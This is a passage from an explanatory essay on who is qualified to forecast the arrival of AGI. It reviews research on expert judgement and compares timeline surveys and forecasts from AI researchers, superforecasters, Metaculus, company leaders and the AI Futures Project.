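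Yudkowsky's guess that the design would level off near GPT-4 looks bad if judged by the best systems, which have improved enormously since. The guess is harder to judge as he stated it, because companies have added reinforcement learning and let models use a great deal of computation while answering. Cotra's calculation covers only training, so it leaves out the computation used while answering. Alexander considers this use of computation a kink in the trend, too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. Someone more sympathetic to Yudkowsky could say that AI has already begun to use computation in a way Cotra's forecast left out.

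We can now begin to test the anchors. If effective computation has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest training runs of late 2026 are equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁹ operations by 2020 standards. That is well past the lifetime anchor, and transformative AI has not appeared. Cotra expected this and gave that anchor only 5%. The same growth would reach the short-horizon anchor in early 2029 and the medium one in 2031. Alexander thinks METR's results have already ruled out the shortest horizon, but METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is the experience a network needs for each lesson in training. Growth may well slow before 2031, since spending can't triple every year for long. If it doesn't, and the medium anchor passes without transformative AI, the bound Karnofsky defended will start to look mistaken, as Moravec's forecast for 2010 was.

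## What would make someone an expert on the feasibility of AGI?

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky made opposite guesses about whether something close to GPT-3's design would be enough for transformative AI, and neither built AI systems for a living. Asking people who do may not settle the question, because someone can know a subject very well and still be bad at predicting it. Psychologists have studied which experts have this problem.

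### When experts predict well

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that psychologists disagreed about how good experts are because they had looked at different tasks. Researchers on decision-making had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while researchers on thinking had mostly studied experts on stable subjects, such as physics.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) summarises James Shanteau's review of how well experts perform in different professions. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts did well, while stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some parts of their work and poor at others.

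Shanteau also listed features of the tasks at which experts tend to do well or badly. Forecasting the arrival of AGI has mostly the bad ones:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when | Forecasting when AGI will arrive |
|---|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | It keeps changing | Companies replace their leading models every few months |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour | The date depends on chips and algorithms, but also on investors and governments |
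| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree | They disagree about what test scores mean |
| The task repeats | The task is unique | AGI can arrive for the first time only once |
| They get feedback | They get none | Nobody gets any until AGI arrives |
| They can divide the problem into parts | They can't | They can, up to a point |
| They have good decision aids | They have few | A few models exist, mostly without independent checks |

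AI Impacts reached a similar view in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), though its researchers had not looked closely at how much each feature matters.

*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, 1997) found that weather forecasters' temperature and precipitation forecasts were highly accurate, and that the differences between tasks were much greater than the differences between forecasters. If the same is true of AGI, finding the best forecaster may matter less than people hope.

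Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Klein studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate what is happening or about to happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot babies who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

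AGI forecasters clearly fail the second condition. AGI has never arrived, so nobody has practised predicting it and found out whether they were right. They are like a nurse who has never seen an infected baby or met anyone who has. It is less clear whether they fail the first condition. AI has some striking regularities, such as the growth of METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon would mean that AGI is a year away.

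A forecaster's confidence is also weak evidence of expertise. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt certain about them.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which made the hunches come true. AI forecasts can have a milder version of this problem because optimistic ones attract money and talent, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Someone who predicts rapid progress and then sees it may find it hard to tell whether they foresaw it or helped cause it.

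These conditions apply to intuition, but people can also predict with a theory. Physicists expected to find the Higgs boson because the theory behind it had already passed many other tests. A well-tested theory of intelligence could support forecasts about AGI in the same way, but no such theory exists. The nearest thing is a model like Cotra's, whose most important assumptions are still largely untested.

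The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political experts' long-range forecasts for about fifteen years. According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend will continue, did at least as well. These findings bear on AGI because its date depends partly on wars, regulation and investment. The engineering may be more predictable, since computing power has grown fairly smoothly. But using a simple rule requires choosing a trend, and METR's horizons and OpenAI's data on its own staff imply very different rates of progress.

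Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, expected AI experts to predict badly for reasons like these. Their database of 95 dated predictions seemed to confirm this, since the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, but that finding rests on a spreadsheet error. Sarma and colleagues still quote it. AI Impacts explained the error in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* The column that Armstrong and Sotala thought separated experts from non-experts recorded how each person had reached a prediction. An expert who offered a model or an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert, and Moravec was counted as both. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. Their theoretical doubts remain, but their data don't show that experts know no more than the public.

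Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, include superior, reproducible performance in their definition of expertise, and note that some researchers identify experts by credentials or reputation instead. There is no such performance to judge for AGI, so anyone journalists call an AGI expert has earned the title through reputation or through success at something else.

### Dividing the question among specialists

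It may still be possible to divide the question into parts that have specialists, as Karnofsky does for transformative AI in *AI Timelines* (2021). Machine learning researchers can estimate what it would cost to train a larger system, and neuroscientists can help them compare it with a brain. Economists can judge whether AI might cause explosive growth, and historians can check how earlier hype turned out. Philosophers and specialists in probability can estimate the chance of success from how many years people have tried and failed. But he finds no field that studies the whole question, and no job or credential that makes someone an expert on it.

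Taking an argument apart also shows whose knowledge is relevant to it. Armstrong and Sotala examine Lucas's argument that Gödel's theorem rules out AI and find a hidden assumption that a program on a real machine behaves more like an ideal reasoner, able to prove everything its rules allow, than like a person. A logician can explain the theorem but has no special authority on whether that assumption is true.

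The parts are hard to combine into one forecast. Neuroscientists could help with Cotra's estimate of how much processing the brain does, and engineers with her projection of computing prices. But no discipline covers her estimate of how much less efficient a machine would be than a brain, which is the part Yudkowsky attacked.

Karnofsky responded to the lack of a field by having specialists check the parts of the forecast. Open Philanthropy, which he helped run at the time, asked machine learning researchers to review Cotra's report and economists to review one on explosive growth. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, written for a contest in critical review, judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports he relied on. Those reviews are a good reason to trust the parts more, but a reviewer who can vouch for the economics can't necessarily vouch for the forecast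 that combines it with everything else.

Karnofsky also doubts that forecasting transformative AI is the right kind of question for an academic field. Political scientists, for example, study how governments and voters interact, and mostly leave it to others to predict who will win the next election. He acknowledges that climate science is an exception, since it puts a lot of effort into forecasting.

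AGI forecasting has become more like a field since 2021. Epoch AI and METR track progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, regularly polls a panel of experts. But Sarma and colleagues still consider AGI forecasting immature. Most of the influential models come from single teams or individuals, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Most of the work appears on blogs and forums, which are open to criticism from anyone but don't require review.

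Karnofsky particularly objects to relying on AI researchers alone. He compares this to asking solar or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change, because they have some of the relevant knowledge but forecasting is a different activity from building.

I think the comparison between AI developers and oil companies forecasting the climate is only half right. Warming depends on how billions of people use energy and how the atmosphere responds, and energy companies don't control or specialise in either. The arrival of AGI depends much more on what happens inside a few laboratories, so AI developers are better placed to forecast it than oil companies are to forecast warming. Asking them is more like asking a solar company when its panels will cost half as much. The company would know a lot but would also have a reason to name an early date. People who distrust AI developers'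 forecasts also have no independent profession the size of climate science to consult.

### What the candidates know, lack and stand to gain

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, concludes in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses". The table below roughly compares the main groups. Its last column lists possible motives, which are not evidence that anyone's forecast is dishonest.

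| Group | What they know | What they lack | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic AI researchers | How the methods work and where they fail | Access to unreleased models, practice at forecasting | Support for their own line of research |
| Laboratory leaders and staff | Results that the public hasn't seen | Practice at long-range forecasting, distance from the project | Investment, recruits, more valuable shares |
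| Cognitive scientists and philosophers | What human thinking involves, whether an argument is valid | Experience of training large models, a way to get from a theory to a date | Vindication of their theories |
| Economists | How technologies spread and affect growth | Knowledge of what the next systems will do | Vindication of their models of growth |
| Superforecasters | How to state probabilities and revise them | Detailed knowledge of AI | A reputation for accuracy |
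| Specialist forecasting groups | Trends in AI, often with forecasting practice | Independent checks on their models | Attention, and grants from funders who care about AI |

Academic AI researchers are not necessarily experts on the feasibility of AGI, because someone can publish papers for years on one type of algorithm without following trends across the field. Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours both suspect that the researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys hadn't thought very hard about the question. The 69-year gap between the researchers' dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for full automation of labour supports that suspicion.

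Cognitive scientists and philosophers have the most to offer on what should count as AGI and on arguments that it is impossible. Economists know most about how a technology spreads once it exists. *My AI Opinions* describes AI economics as a field of smart experts insisting that this spread is very hard to achieve. They may well be right, but slow adoption would mostly affect when AGI changes the economy. Its main effect on whether a laboratory can build AGI is that companies would have less to spend on the next system.

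Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions, often about politics. This record is evidence of skill, but they developed that skill on questions whose answers were soon known. According to 80,000 Hours, a group of 33 superforecasters who forecast AGI in 2022 also made predictions about the growth of training computation that have already proved wrong.

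Superforecasters and subject experts spent months discussing AI risk in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and still disagreed substantially at the end. Sarma and colleagues take this as a sign that skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range questions. It could equally mean that the subject experts were wrong. It is safer to conclude that neither side had an argument strong enough to persuade the other.

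Specialist forecasting groups try to combine both kinds of knowledge. Samotsvety, a team with an excellent forecasting record, has studied AI much more closely than most superforecasters. But people who choose to forecast AI probably already think it is important. These groups also overlap. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, helped produce the forecasts for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Agreement between two such groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

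Funders can also push forecasters towards later dates for AGI. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky asks whether, before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy ever gave anyone who expected AGI in much less than 30 years power over a substantial amount of its money. If it didn't, forecasters who depended on its grants had a reason to stay close to its views. But he was asking for evidence and acknowledged that insiders might know better, so this is only an allegation.

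### The view from inside the companies

People at the leading AI companies have the best information about what comes next. They see unreleased models and know about unpublished techniques. According to Sarma and colleagues, the companies also hold the most informative data on how far AI is automating AI research, such as internal productivity measures and records of code changes. 80,000 Hours thinks that company leaders have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, though too optimistic.

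Insiders may even meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise in predicting how the next model will turn out. They repeatedly guess the result of a training run and then see it, so some have probably become good at this. But that skill doesn't necessarily extend to AGI. If nobody knows how to make a model keep learning without forgetting, knowing about next year's model may not help much in judging when somebody will find out. Insiders therefore have a much larger advantage in forecasting the next year or so than in forecasting 2040.

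Daily experience can also mislead insiders. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, described by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools than without them but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since, so they may no longer slow programmers down. But the trial shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool helps them at all, which is a reason for caution about insiders' impressions of how much AI speeds up their research.

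The most familiar objection to insiders is that their companies can raise more money by persuading investors that AGI is near. Competition also gives companies a reason to present their results favourably. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in a public chatbot ranking that differed substantially from the version it released. Both cases are reasons to check the evidence that companies choose to publish, though neither shows that anyone lied about when AGI will arrive.

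One reply is that large technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year of their own money on AI, which would be a very expensive way to support a story. But Sarma and colleagues note that the companies spending the most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, so the spending is not independent confirmation. A company may also spend because it fears a rival. If coming second would ruin it, a 10% chance that AGI is near could be enough reason to spend.

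Loyalty may also matter. An employee who says publicly that her company's main goal is out of reach may damage her colleagues' work and the value of her own shares. It is hard to tell how often this keeps people quiet.

Self-selection can bias a group even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose half of all AI researchers think AGI is near, and they are three times as likely as the other half to join a company trying to build it. Three-quarters of the company's researchers will think AGI is near, even if none of them has learned anything there. An outsider who assumes this majority reflects secret knowledge will be mistaken.

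The old database of predictions fits this pattern. When Armstrong sorted it again by profession, 54% of the predictions by AGI researchers said AI would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The data are sparse, and the AGI researchers might have been more optimistic because they knew more. In its 2015 analysis, AI Impacts guessed that selection for optimism could make a group's median about two decades too early. Most forecasts then were for decades ahead, so adding twenty years to every forecast now would be crude.

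Selection affects sceptics too. A researcher who thinks language models are a dead end has a good reason to work somewhere that isn't building them. If a university department hires several such people, their agreement is no better evidence than agreement among a company's staff.

### If nobody is qualified

By the standards of Shanteau, Kahneman and Klein, it is nearly true that nobody is qualified to forecast the date of AGI. Karnofsky imagines a sceptic who therefore asks him to come back when there is a mature field, with hundreds or thousands of experts who have criticised one another's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change.

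Karnofsky has some sympathy with the sceptic and agrees that the discussion is too small, homogeneous and insular. He replies that AI may arrive before such a field does, that publicising the arguments is the best way to attract people who can refute them, and that someone who always waits for consensus will never be early to an important problem. These are good reasons to act under uncertainty, but they aren't evidence that AGI will arrive soon. Karnofsky also accepts that his approach carries some risk of self-delusion.

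Many people instead take the lack of qualified experts as a reason to think that AGI isn't near, which used to be the default assumption. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls in her first Substack post that saying anything like human-level AI might arrive in the first half of this century was once a bold claim that required strong evidence. As an example, she cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 arguing that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%.

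But distrust of experts is mainly a reason for wider uncertainty, which can raise or lower the chance of AGI soon, depending on someone's initial forecast. Suppose Anna's median forecast is that AGI is about 40 years away, and she gives it a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Ben's median is about 10 years, and he gives it a 90% chance of arriving within 20. Both then decide that they have trusted experts too much. They keep the same medians but double the spread of their forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where half the median time and twice the median time are equally far from the median. If their forecasts follow a bell curve on that scale, Anna's chance of AGI within 20 years rises to 26%, and Ben's falls to 74%.

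The sceptic could fairly object that Ben shouldn't keep his median, since he got it from the experts he no longer trusts. If he discards everything they told him, he is left with something like Davidson's estimate from the history of failed attempts, which gave about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. So scepticism can support "not soon" for someone who believed "soon" on authority. It supports that conclusion less well for someone who has looked at what the systems can do, because a computer-checked proof or a failed attempt at an office task is evidence no matter who reports it, if others can check it.

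People who expect AGI soon can also use the lack of experts to defend their view. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *broad timelines*, one participant who expects AI to automate AI research within a few years writes that deferring to other experts would not make this forecast much later. Giving those experts little weight is defensible if they have no proven skill at predicting AGI. But the participant has never had feedback on predicting AGI either, so distrusting the experts does not justify more confidence in one's own forecast.

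## What do the different groups of experts predict?

Experts who gave dates in 2026 put human-level AI anywhere from about 2028 to 2050, and some said it had already arrived. The earliest dates came mostly from people who work at AI companies or forecast AI full time. The range partly reflects real disagreement, but the groups also answered different questions, sometimes more than a year apart.

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys. Researchers answered its fourth in December 2024, and the group published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) by 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its own panel in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI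 Timelines* gives median arrival dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, the median forecast in February 2026 was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In October the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A month later the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published the most aggressive forecast of all. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

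In the table, the median is the year by which a group gives even odds of arrival, unless the entry says otherwise.

| Group | When asked | Sample | What has to arrive | Median year | Spread and related figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups of AI experts | 2012–13 | 170 | AI that does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 10% by 2022, 90% by 2075 |
| Published AI researchers | 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2061 | 10% by 2025 |
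| Published AI researchers | 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2059 | Full automation of labour: 2164 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 | 10% by 2027; full automation of labour: 2116 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 | HLMI | 2042 | Full automation of labour: 2098 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 33 | AI that passes Metaculus's four tests | – | 25% by 2048 |
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | A handful | AGI, seldom defined | 2027–2030 (range of their dates) | – |
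| Metaculus users | February 2026 | Nearly 2,000 | AI that passes four tests, one of them with a robot | 2033 | 25% by 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | A standing panel | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | 80% before 2100 |
| Cybernews's researchers | October 2026 | 103 | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 2029–2031 (middle respondent) | 22.3% say it exists, 3.9% say it can't be built |
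| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Six authors | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | About 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 |

### AI researchers' dates since 2016

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 their answers implied that HLMI was 45 years away. In 2022 the answers implied 37 years, so the expected date had hardly moved, although GPT-3 had appeared in the meantime. The two rounds are fairly comparable because, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the second was a rerun of the first, with almost identical questions put to authors from the same two conferences.

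The big change came in the next fourteen months, when the date moved 12 years earlier, from 2059 to 2047. (Grace and colleagues give 13, presumably because they compare unrounded dates.) OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 between the two surveys, and the obvious explanation is that these systems changed people's minds. Some of the 12 years could also come from a change in who was surveyed. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly all the previous survey's questions but recruited from six conferences and journals, up from two.

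The fourth survey again drew on six venues, and its expected date was another five years earlier. Portfolio points out that the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over the whole series. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 to the earlier expected date.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, about the same date as in the 2016 survey. But researchers who had also answered in 2016 changed their date from 2062 to 2076. Too few people answered twice for the shift to be statistically significant. Still, it shows why it would be useful to ask the same people each time, since individuals can change their views even when the figure from fresh samples stays stable. Zhang and colleagues also reworded many of the questions, so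 their 2060 date isn't quite comparable with AI Impacts' dates.

Most of the people AI Impacts contacts don't reply. About 21% did in 2016, but only 10% did in the fourth survey. For that survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded to the third survey at similar rates. That makes a skewed sample less likely, but it doesn't show whether the people who replied within each group thought the same as those who didn't. People who are alarmed by AI have more reason to spend time on the survey than people who find the question silly.

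The fourth survey's authors think its sample also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from. Company researchers tend to expect AGI sooner, so including more of them would probably have given an earlier date. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so they predate nearly all the results that people now cite as evidence that AGI is near.

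Cybernews's poll is much more recent. Of its respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected it between 2029 and 2031. Cybernews's AGI only has to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier than beating people at every task on both quality and cost, so the poll doesn't show that researchers' forecasts have become a decade earlier since 2024. The sample was also small, with 103 respondents, so the 22.3% represents 23 people.

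In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of respondents thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, which fits the doubts about scaling in the AAAI survey. But 66% thought AGI had already arrived or would arrive within five years. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents held both views, which means they expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

### How the wording changes the date

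AI Impacts asks different participants different questions, so its surveys can show how wording affects forecasts. In 2023, some participants gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others for full automation of labour, according to the LessWrong post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The first group's combined forecast was 2047, and the second group's was 2116.

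AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the second group is very unlikely to have contained the sceptics by chance. Since an occupation is a set of tasks, the two events can't plausibly be 69 years apart. Most of the gap must therefore come from how people respond to the two questions. The gap was still 56 years in the fourth survey, and Portfolio reports that the authors don't yet know why it is so large.

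The order of the questions may be part of the reason. Before giving a date for full automation, participants estimated when machines would be able to do several specific jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

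Neither group's answer is clearly better. Thinking through concrete cases usually helps people avoid glib forecasts, but it may also lead them to imagine future workplaces with today's machines. News reports and forecasters mostly quote the HLMI date alone, which makes researchers look more confident about an early arrival than their answers as a whole justify.

Other answers in the 2023 survey are also hard to reconcile. The pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. But 80,000 Hours reports that the median estimate for AI being able to do an AI researcher's job was 5% by 2033 and 10% by 2043. These answers conflict because an AI that can do every task can also do an AI researcher's. Some of the discrepancy may arise because a few very confident answers can raise an average, such as the pooled forecast, without affecting a median.

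The framing of the question affects forecasts even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asks some people for the years in which the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It gives others fixed numbers of years and asks for the probability that HLMI will have arrived by then. People who are asked for probabilities give answers that imply later dates, although both questions ask about the same probability curve. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years, as much as they shifted after ChatGPT.

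One plausible explanation is that people asked for the year when the chance reaches 90% may assume that such a year exists and isn't extremely distant. People asked for the probability within ten years can answer 1%. AI Impacts combines both kinds of answer in its headline date, which therefore falls between the dates the two questions would produce separately.

Combining the answers adds some uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each participant provides only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts must use judgement both to fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and to merge the curves into one. If someone gives a 20% chance of full automation within 50 years, and the chance is the same every year, the total probability reaches 50% after 155 years. If the yearly chance instead grows steadily from zero,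 it reaches 50% after 88 years. The participant gave neither date, and the analyst's choice of curve moves it by 67 years. Dates like 2116 are especially sensitive to this choice because they lie far beyond many people's answers. Smaller discrepancies may have similar causes. For example, Portfolio gives the 2016 result as 2061, while *Forecasting AI Progress* gives it as 2058.

A single combined date also hides how much the participants disagree. In the 2016 survey, researchers from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74. In the 2023 survey, some participants gave dates within a few years and others gave dates hundreds of years away. If a quarter of a sample sees no chance of HLMI before 2100, the combined probability can reach 50% before then only if the other three-quarters average 67%. The combined date may then be one that hardly anyone in the sample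 believes.

### The quarrel over who speaks for the field

A survey of this kind caused a public argument in 2016. Nick Bostrom had run it with Vincent Müller and used it in his book *Superintelligence*, and Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, thought they had asked the wrong people. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and only 29 from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers.

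Etzioni therefore had AAAI poll its Fellows, members honoured for their contributions to the field. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when people would achieve it. Of 193 Fellows, 80 replied. None said within ten years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (*MIT Technology Review*) that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

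Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a poll about timing. A person can expect superintelligence in 40 years and still be worried about it now. Russell was worried, and he had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll.

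Etzioni had a good point about the sample, since people who go to AGI conferences have already decided that the subject deserves their time. But the effect on the predicted date was fairly small. The median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2040 among the AGI conference-goers and 2050 among the most cited researchers.

The two polls were also more compatible than the argument suggested. "More than 25 years" from 2016 means any time after 2041, which includes 2050, the date the most cited researchers had given for a much easier target than superintelligence. Etzioni's widest option grouped someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 with someone who expected it in 2500, so his poll couldn't show whether the Fellows disagreed with Bostrom's respondents.

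The quarter who answered "never" were mostly very accomplished people, and their answers are harder to explain away. But Etzioni asked when "we will achieve" superintelligence, so someone could have answered "never" because they thought it was impossible, expected people to decide against it, or expected civilisation to collapse first. In Cybernews's later poll, 3.9% said AGI can't be built. The difference between the two figures is weak evidence of how many people have changed their minds, because AGI is a lower target than superintelligence and Cybernews asked whether it can be built at all.

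### Panels and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, to avoid some of these problems. The panel includes computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy researchers, and the institute also puts questions to superforecasters and the public. Most of the questions are about whether specific events will happen in the near future. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the institute then measures how accurate each group has been. It surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can see whether a forecast has changed because individuals revised their views. AI Impacts can't see this because it surveys a new sample each time.

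LEAP's AGI question is harder to score. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI existed. The 2050 date applies only if that happens. A forecaster with exactly these numbers would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would put the even-odds date later. People who quote 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not leave out this condition.

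The question also depends on the panel reaching agreement. Since people still disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI, a majority might take years to form after a system had met the definition. This may partly explain why LEAP's date is later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though LEAP leaves out mainly physical jobs, which HLMI includes. The difference may also arise because LEAP surveys economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than people who publish AI papers.

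Metaculus counts AGI as having arrived when a single system can pass a long conversational test against a person, answer difficult exam questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car with a robot. 80,000 Hours criticises this definition as both too strict and too lenient. The robotics test could delay the date by years even if AI could already do most office work. A system could also pass all four tests and still be unable to work on its own for weeks or have a new scientific idea.

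Metaculus's median has moved more than any other in the table. The median forecast put AGI about 50 years away in 2020 and seven years away in February 2026. It had moved two years later during the twelve months before that. In late July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed a median of October 2032. The definition stayed the same, so new evidence probably explains much of the long-run drop. But the group of forecasters also changed between 2020 and 2026, since anyone can join, and people who are very interested in AI are more likely to do so.

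Superforecasters look much less conservative in 2026 than they did in 2022, but again the comparison is unreliable. The 33 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave AGI, as defined by Metaculus's tests, a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. LEAP's superforecasters now give even odds by 2047, but they are answering a different question, which assumes that AGI arrives this century. They also chose a slightly earlier year than LEAP's experts, contrary to the common view that generalists are more cautious than specialists.

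That picture does fit a question about the speed of AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. The estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This must be the superforecasters' estimate, since the specialists' was already higher. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become that good at research, and less of it was about what would follow if it did.

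### Company leaders and the AI Futures Project

According to 80,000 Hours, the leaders of AI companies were saying at the start of 2025 that AGI would arrive in two to five years. About a year later, Sarma and colleagues wrote that some credible forecasters, including company leaders, expected it in one to four years. Both ranges run from 2027 to 2030, so the leaders' predicted dates held steady during a year in which Metaculus's forecast moved later and the most recent survey of AI researchers was awaiting publication.

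More recent statements from the companies mostly concern automated research. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028 (reported by The Decoder in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*). OpenAI's target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but a company can set a target without thinking it will probably meet it.

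Employees seem to share some of this confidence. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers mostly agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics and go on to develop AI by itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how large that difference is across the field.

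Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, is probably the forecaster journalists quote most often. His dates are easy to get wrong because he has forecast several different milestones and moved the dates both earlier and later. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, many readers took the year in its title to be his median. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, which is consistent with a later median because more than half the probability can fall after the most likely year. The other authors' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

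That December the group replaced its forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed research would speed up less before then. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* presented the change as a delay to a "doom timeline" and reported that the model now predicted autonomous coding in the 2030s, though Kokotajlo's own median for that milestone was late 2029. The newspaper accurately quoted him as saying that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, so both evidence and a better model contributed to the delay.

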